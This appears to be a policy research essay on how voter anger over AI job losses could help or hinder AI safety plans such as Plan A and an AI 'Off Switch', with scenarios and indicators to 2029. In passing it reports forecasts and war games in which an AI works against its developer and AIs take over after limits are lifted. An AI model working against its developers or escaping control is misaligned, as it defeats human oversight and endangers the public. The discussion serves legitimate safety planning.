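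Who does the testing may matter more. In Anthropic's survey, 43 percent trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, while only 20 percent trusted the federal government and slightly fewer trusted the companies. Pew found that 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. These results favor testers independent of both the government and the companies, although people might trust them less if developers chose and paid them.

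These results measure trust in general and do not separate anger about jobs from doubts about safety, so they cannot show whether one causes the other. A direct test could give all participants the same report that a new model is safe, but randomly vary whether it came from the developer or an outside laboratory. Half the participants would first read about layoffs that the developer's products had caused. Outside testing could keep anger over jobs from reducing trust in safety information if reading about the layoffs made people doubt only the developer's report, but not if it made them doubt both reports.

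## Which assumptions in safety plans would change

Two of the best-known scenarios for advanced AI already include job loss and public anger. In both, the anger helps make politicians take AI seriously. Planners also have to consider that voters angry about jobs may want something that conflicts with the plan.

### What the plans assume about politics

Karnofsky's nearcasts treat politics as nearly constant. How long his imaginary company, Magma, can delay a system depends on its lead over competitors, not on Congress or an election.

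*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives the public a larger part. It is a forecast, not a plan, and follows a fictional developer, OpenBrain. By late 2026, AI has disrupted the job market for junior programmers, and 10,000 people protest in Washington. In July 2027, OpenBrain releases a cheap AI worker, and 60 percent of Americans disapprove of the company. The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market and concentrates on beating China.

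That is enough until October 2027, when someone leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's newest AI may be working against the company. One in five Americans then names AI as the country's most important problem, and many lawmakers want to stop it, some because of jobs and some because of the danger. Job loss adds to the pressure, but the safety scandal forces the government to set up a committee with OpenBrain to oversee the company.

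In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended Plan A, in which the United States and China slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Each country puts new AI chips in data centers that the other can inspect, and publishes the research done there. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of both scenarios, openly states the main political assumption, which is that America "makes only good choices" while other countries act in their own interests.

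In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, describes how AI's effects on the labor market cause a political awakening by 2028, and AI becomes the main topic of the presidential election. The candidates can choose to race ahead, slow down by a few months, slow down while sabotaging China, shut everything down, or follow Plan A. Kokotajlo expects large parts of the public to want the shutdown. The project puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 percent.

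Voters who want to keep their jobs have a good reason to prefer the shutdown. Under Plan A, only 8 percent of Americans still have paid work by 2036 or 2037, and a "citizens' dividend" supports the rest. A candidate could hardly campaign for this plan while promising to protect jobs. A reader of the launch post suggested that candidates might compete to offer the simplest and most drastic answer, such as a government takeover of the AI companies.

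Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, assume less about voters. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers extinction the likely result of current AI development. They want a worldwide halt "if and when there is sufficient political will", and think there is too little now. In the meantime, they want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI projects. A government could build it without agreeing to a halt, so work could start before there is enough support for one. But the plan doesn't address whether the people whose support eventually makes a halt possible would want the kind of halt it prepares for.

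Governments have begun to plan for job loss. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* treats labor displacement as one of the main uncertainties behind its scenarios.

### Computing power keeps growing

Many forecasts of AI progress assume that computing power will keep growing at its recent rate. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, according to 80,000 Hours. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in the 28 months from January 2027. If limits on data centers lengthened the doubling time to 14 months, it would grow only fourfold.

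In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo gave a rough guess that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast. By that rule, a developer with a quarter of the expected computing power would do research about half as fast.

A moratorium would help safety if researchers used the delay well. It would also leave less computing power for a later race. Plan A, by contrast, lets capacity grow for years, so it needs a way to destroy the new data centers if the agreement breaks down. But if a national moratorium pushed construction abroad, a later agreement would be harder to enforce.

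There is good evidence of opposition to data centers. Voters opposed them in 40 of 41 local measures in November, and *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reported in July that a moratorium was becoming a mainstream idea among House Democrats. The evidence that fear for jobs drives this opposition is much weaker. The largest technology companies were also still building on a huge scale.

### Political will is scarce and steady

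Political will may suddenly become plentiful. McGuire predicts in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, although it was not on Gallup's latest list of voters' concerns when he wrote. Officials can also change their minds without pressure from voters. Within months, the Trump administration went from opposing AI regulation to restricting new models, though it did so because of hacking rather than jobs.

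More political will to act on AI would not necessarily help safety. Congress might pass a jobs program and a tax, decide that it had dealt with AI, and move on. Even the time gained by a limit on development could go to waste if the limit's supporters cared only about jobs.

Kokotajlo's team has seen something like this in its war games, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. In one recent game, governments restricted computing power for AI development without making the research public. Few people could study the AIs, so after several years they had made little progress on controlling them. A new administration then lifted the limits, and the AIs took over. Kokotajlo thinks this sort of thing has happened about twice in roughly 100 games. In a typical game, the public gets very angry but achieves little.

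The games show how a plan can fail, but they are poor evidence of how likely each failure is, because the results depend on what the players believe about politics. Union demands are more direct evidence. They have mostly been for workplace rules, which suggests that anger over jobs would not automatically produce support for safety research.

### Experts and companies shape the rules

Plan A needs specialists to write detailed rules for inspecting data centers. Once AI becomes an election issue, candidates and unions have more influence over which rules get written. California's 2026 workplace laws came out of a contest between unions and business.

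A politician can take up both job losses and AI safety. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, also campaigned for Congress on an "AI dividend" in case AI caused large-scale job losses, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). A legislator like Bores could win office on concern about jobs and then ask specialists to write safety rules.

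That would help safety, but a contest to propose the most dramatic measure would probably harm it. A government that took over the AI companies could slow them down, but it could also use them to race China. Barnett and Scher consider such a race unacceptably dangerous.

Unions have influenced workplace laws, but AI executives had enough influence in September to reach a voluntary accord with Trump. Public distrust of AI developers may help independent experts, whom people trust more than the developers or the federal government.

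### Developers can pay for safety and cooperate

Suppose a developer has $50 billion a year in AI revenue and spends 1 percent of that, or $500 million, on safety research. Casar's tax would start at 3 percent of revenue, or $1.5 billion, three times the safety budget. The company would not have to cut safety research to pay the tax, but it would have less money to divide between safety research and products.

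Safety research outside the companies could also lose funding. Guggenheim reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, many of them about to become very rich, were looking for causes to support. If Sanders's fund took half of the companies' equity, it would roughly halve the value of the employees' shares, and any donations they made would probably shrink.

Cooperation may suffer more than budgets, because a developer that expects blame for job losses has a reason not to release its best model. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses its newest models to speed up its own research without releasing them, and officials notice that this gives them some time before job losses begin. Strict limits on office AI could have a similar effect in reality, because computing power that would have served customers could be used for training.

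There is little direct evidence that job politics has made developers less cooperative. Kokotajlo says that 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition in 2026 calling for the government to be able to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic in effect endorsed it. At the proposed tax rates, secrecy seems a greater danger than lost revenue.

### The governing coalition keeps its position

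The assumption that the same coalition will hold power until 2030 has already failed in part. In the summer of 2026, Noema's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* described Trump's coalition as headed for defeat in the midterms, and the coalition lost both chambers of Congress. Gas and grocery prices explain the result better than AI does. A plan that depends on this assumption is therefore unsafe, even if nobody votes based on AI.

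A change of government can help start a safety plan, but it can also end one. Plan A would have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. For illustration, if each new president had an 80 percent chance of keeping the agreement, it would have a 64 percent chance of surviving both elections. At 90 percent each, the chance would be 81 percent.

The citizens' dividend might help the agreement last. Alexander explains that it is tied to computing power, so it grows from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. If the agreement broke down, the two countries would destroy the new data centers and voters would lose most of their income. But because the dividend grows with computing power, voters would also be reluctant to accept a slower pace, even if researchers found they needed more time. Nobody has tested how voters respond to payments on this scale.

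### Three scenarios to 2029

Plan A is easier to test than most plans because its steps have dates. Kokotajlo has since revised it. He told Lawfare that he regrets having nothing important happen in the plan before the agreement with China, and that the United States should probably regulate its own developers first. He suggests tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and limiting how much computing power developers use for research.

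#### Unemployment stays near 4 percent

AI can displace many workers without raising unemployment much. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Guggenheim that 10 percent job displacement within the next decade is likely. Spread evenly, that would be about 1.7 million American workers a year, roughly the number employers lay off in an ordinary month. If most of them found other work, unemployment could stay near 4 percent.

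In 2027 the new Congress holds hearings on AI and jobs and passes a law on reporting layoffs. Data centers remain the main local dispute. The 2028 candidates argue about prices, and the winner takes office in January 2029 without having promised much about AI.

In that case, there is no widespread public anger to build support for Plan A. The plan could still go ahead if a serious hacking incident frightened both governments, since fear of hacking already changed American policy in 2026. A planner in this scenario should work mostly with security officials and have a draft agreement ready.

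#### Unemployment rises two points and people blame AI

A recession could bring this about quickly. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of automation-related job losses occur in the first year of recessions. In one hypothetical scenario, a recession begins in late 2027, and unemployment reaches 6 percent by the summer of 2028. Employers mention AI in many layoff announcements, and both presidential candidates promise to act. The new Congress passes a jobs law in mid-2029.

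AI now has the political attention that Plan A needs, but voters want help with jobs first. They may also dislike some of the plan's safety measures. Kokotajlo suggests, for example, requiring developers to use 80 percent of their computing power for customers and only 20 percent for research. A company that now uses 60 percent for customers would have a third more computing power to sell. The rule would slow dangerous research, but it could also make AI workers cheaper and more plentiful.

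The dividend cannot solve this problem in 2029. Paying $25,000 to each of about 350 million people would cost almost $9 trillion, more than one and a half times current federal revenue. Plan A would fund it from growth that comes only after AI has automated much of the economy. Until then, displaced workers would need unemployment insurance or something similar.

A planner could support those benefits and ask Congress to include outside testing of AI models in the same bill. A president elected to protect jobs might still prefer a moratorium to Plan A. In that case, a planner's most useful addition would be public money and computing power to advance safety research during the delay.

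#### Office jobs fall as AI takes over AI research

Kokotajlo thinks there is about an even chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Suppose that happens in November 2028, while businesses are also replacing office staff with AI. In a thought experiment reported by Euronews (2026), a recession begins by mid-2027 and unemployment rises above 10 percent in 2028, as displaced office workers move into lower-paid jobs. Ten percent of the American labor force is almost 17 million people.

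The outgoing president has two months left in office. Congress can send money to the unemployed quickly, as it did in 2020, but it has no time to design rules for AI research. Kokotajlo guesses that superintelligence could follow automated research within months or a year, so Plan A's agreement with China, which starts in 2029, might come too late.

The government could order developers to stop their research within days. To check that they obeyed, and to show China that they had, it would need inspection equipment in the data centers. Alexander estimates that this equipment would take one to two years to prepare, so work would have to begin by November 2027.

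Public anger could also push the government toward the wrong response. An order to remove AI agents from offices would address the most visible complaint, but it would free computing power for automated research at AI companies. A planner should press for any emergency order to cover what happens inside those companies as well.

#### Which steps hold up

The table compares the main steps of the revised Plan A. The entries are judgments about invented scenarios.

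| Step | Unemployment near 4% | Two points higher, AI blamed | Office jobs fall as AI automates research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare inspection equipment and track chips | Useful | Useful | Essential, but only if work starts by late 2027 |
| Protect whistleblowers and require outside testing | Possible if the president agrees | Easier, perhaps as part of a jobs law | Too late unless already law |
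| Limit the share of computing power used for research | Little public demand | May anger workers | Possible by emergency order |
| Agree a slowdown with China in 2029 | Needs a security scare | Competes with demands for a shutdown | May come too late |
| Pay a citizens' dividend | Little demand | Popular, but too expensive at the planned size | Urgent, but still too expensive |

Tracking chips and preparing inspection equipment are worthwhile in all three scenarios. 80,000 Hours puts the cost of the initial hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars, and no voter has to give up a job or a payment for it. These measures are close to what Barnett and Scher want from an Off Switch. Legal authority to pause research in an emergency should accompany them, because without it a court might block a pause order.

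Suppose the three scenarios have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. To match the expected benefit of equipment that is equally useful in all three, a campaign that succeeds only in the second would have to do more than three times as much good when it succeeded. This is a reason to start with the equipment, but not to ignore the campaign, since equipment does nothing if no government decides to use it.

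### What a planner could watch

Each scenario would produce early signs, so a planner does not have to guess which one will come true. The levels in the table are rough, but choosing them in advance is better than deciding after each alarming headline.

| Indicator | Late 2026 | Level that should prompt a change | Change to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | Draft safety measures that could go into a jobs law |
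| Experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI | No gap like the 19% among young workers | Employment 5% lower than if it had kept pace with other jobs | Expect pressure from established workers and their unions |
| Voters who name AI as their main issue | About 1% | 5% in two national polls in a row | Prepare for candidates, not only officials, to set policy |
| State limits on data centers | One-year moratorium in New York | A moratorium in Virginia | Lower forecasts of American computing power and watch construction abroad |
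| Union demands | Mostly workplace rules | The AFL-CIO campaigns for limits on training | Plan for a broad alliance on development limits |
| Speed of AI research | Claude writes over 80% of the code Anthropic merges | A leading developer reports that AI has doubled its research speed | Stop relying on laws that have not yet passed |

The unemployment level is set at 5 percent, one point below Hall's threshold for a backlash, to give planners time. If unemployment rose as fast as it did in 2008, it would reach 6 percent about six months later. A general recession could also push unemployment to 5 percent, so a planner should check whether people blame AI before assuming that the second scenario has begun.

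For experienced workers, the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use would be a better guide than layoff announcements. Voters can see lost careers more easily than missing graduate jobs. In the opinion polls, 5 percent is a low threshold compared with the 20 percent in *AI 2027*. In a sample of 1,000, it would be 50 people instead of 10, a difference too large to be chance.

Research speed is the hardest of these to observe, because the public depends on what developers choose to report. It could also change fastest. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI makes progress on algorithms three times as fast in January 2027 as people alone could, and ten times as fast by June. A planner who waited to see the trend in unemployment figures could lose most of the time available.

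The indicators may also conflict. If research speeds up sharply while unemployment stays near 4 percent and few voters name AI as a major concern, transformative AI may arrive before job losses become a major political issue. A planner should then assume that the current president and Congress will make the important decisions, and focus on what those officials could do within months.
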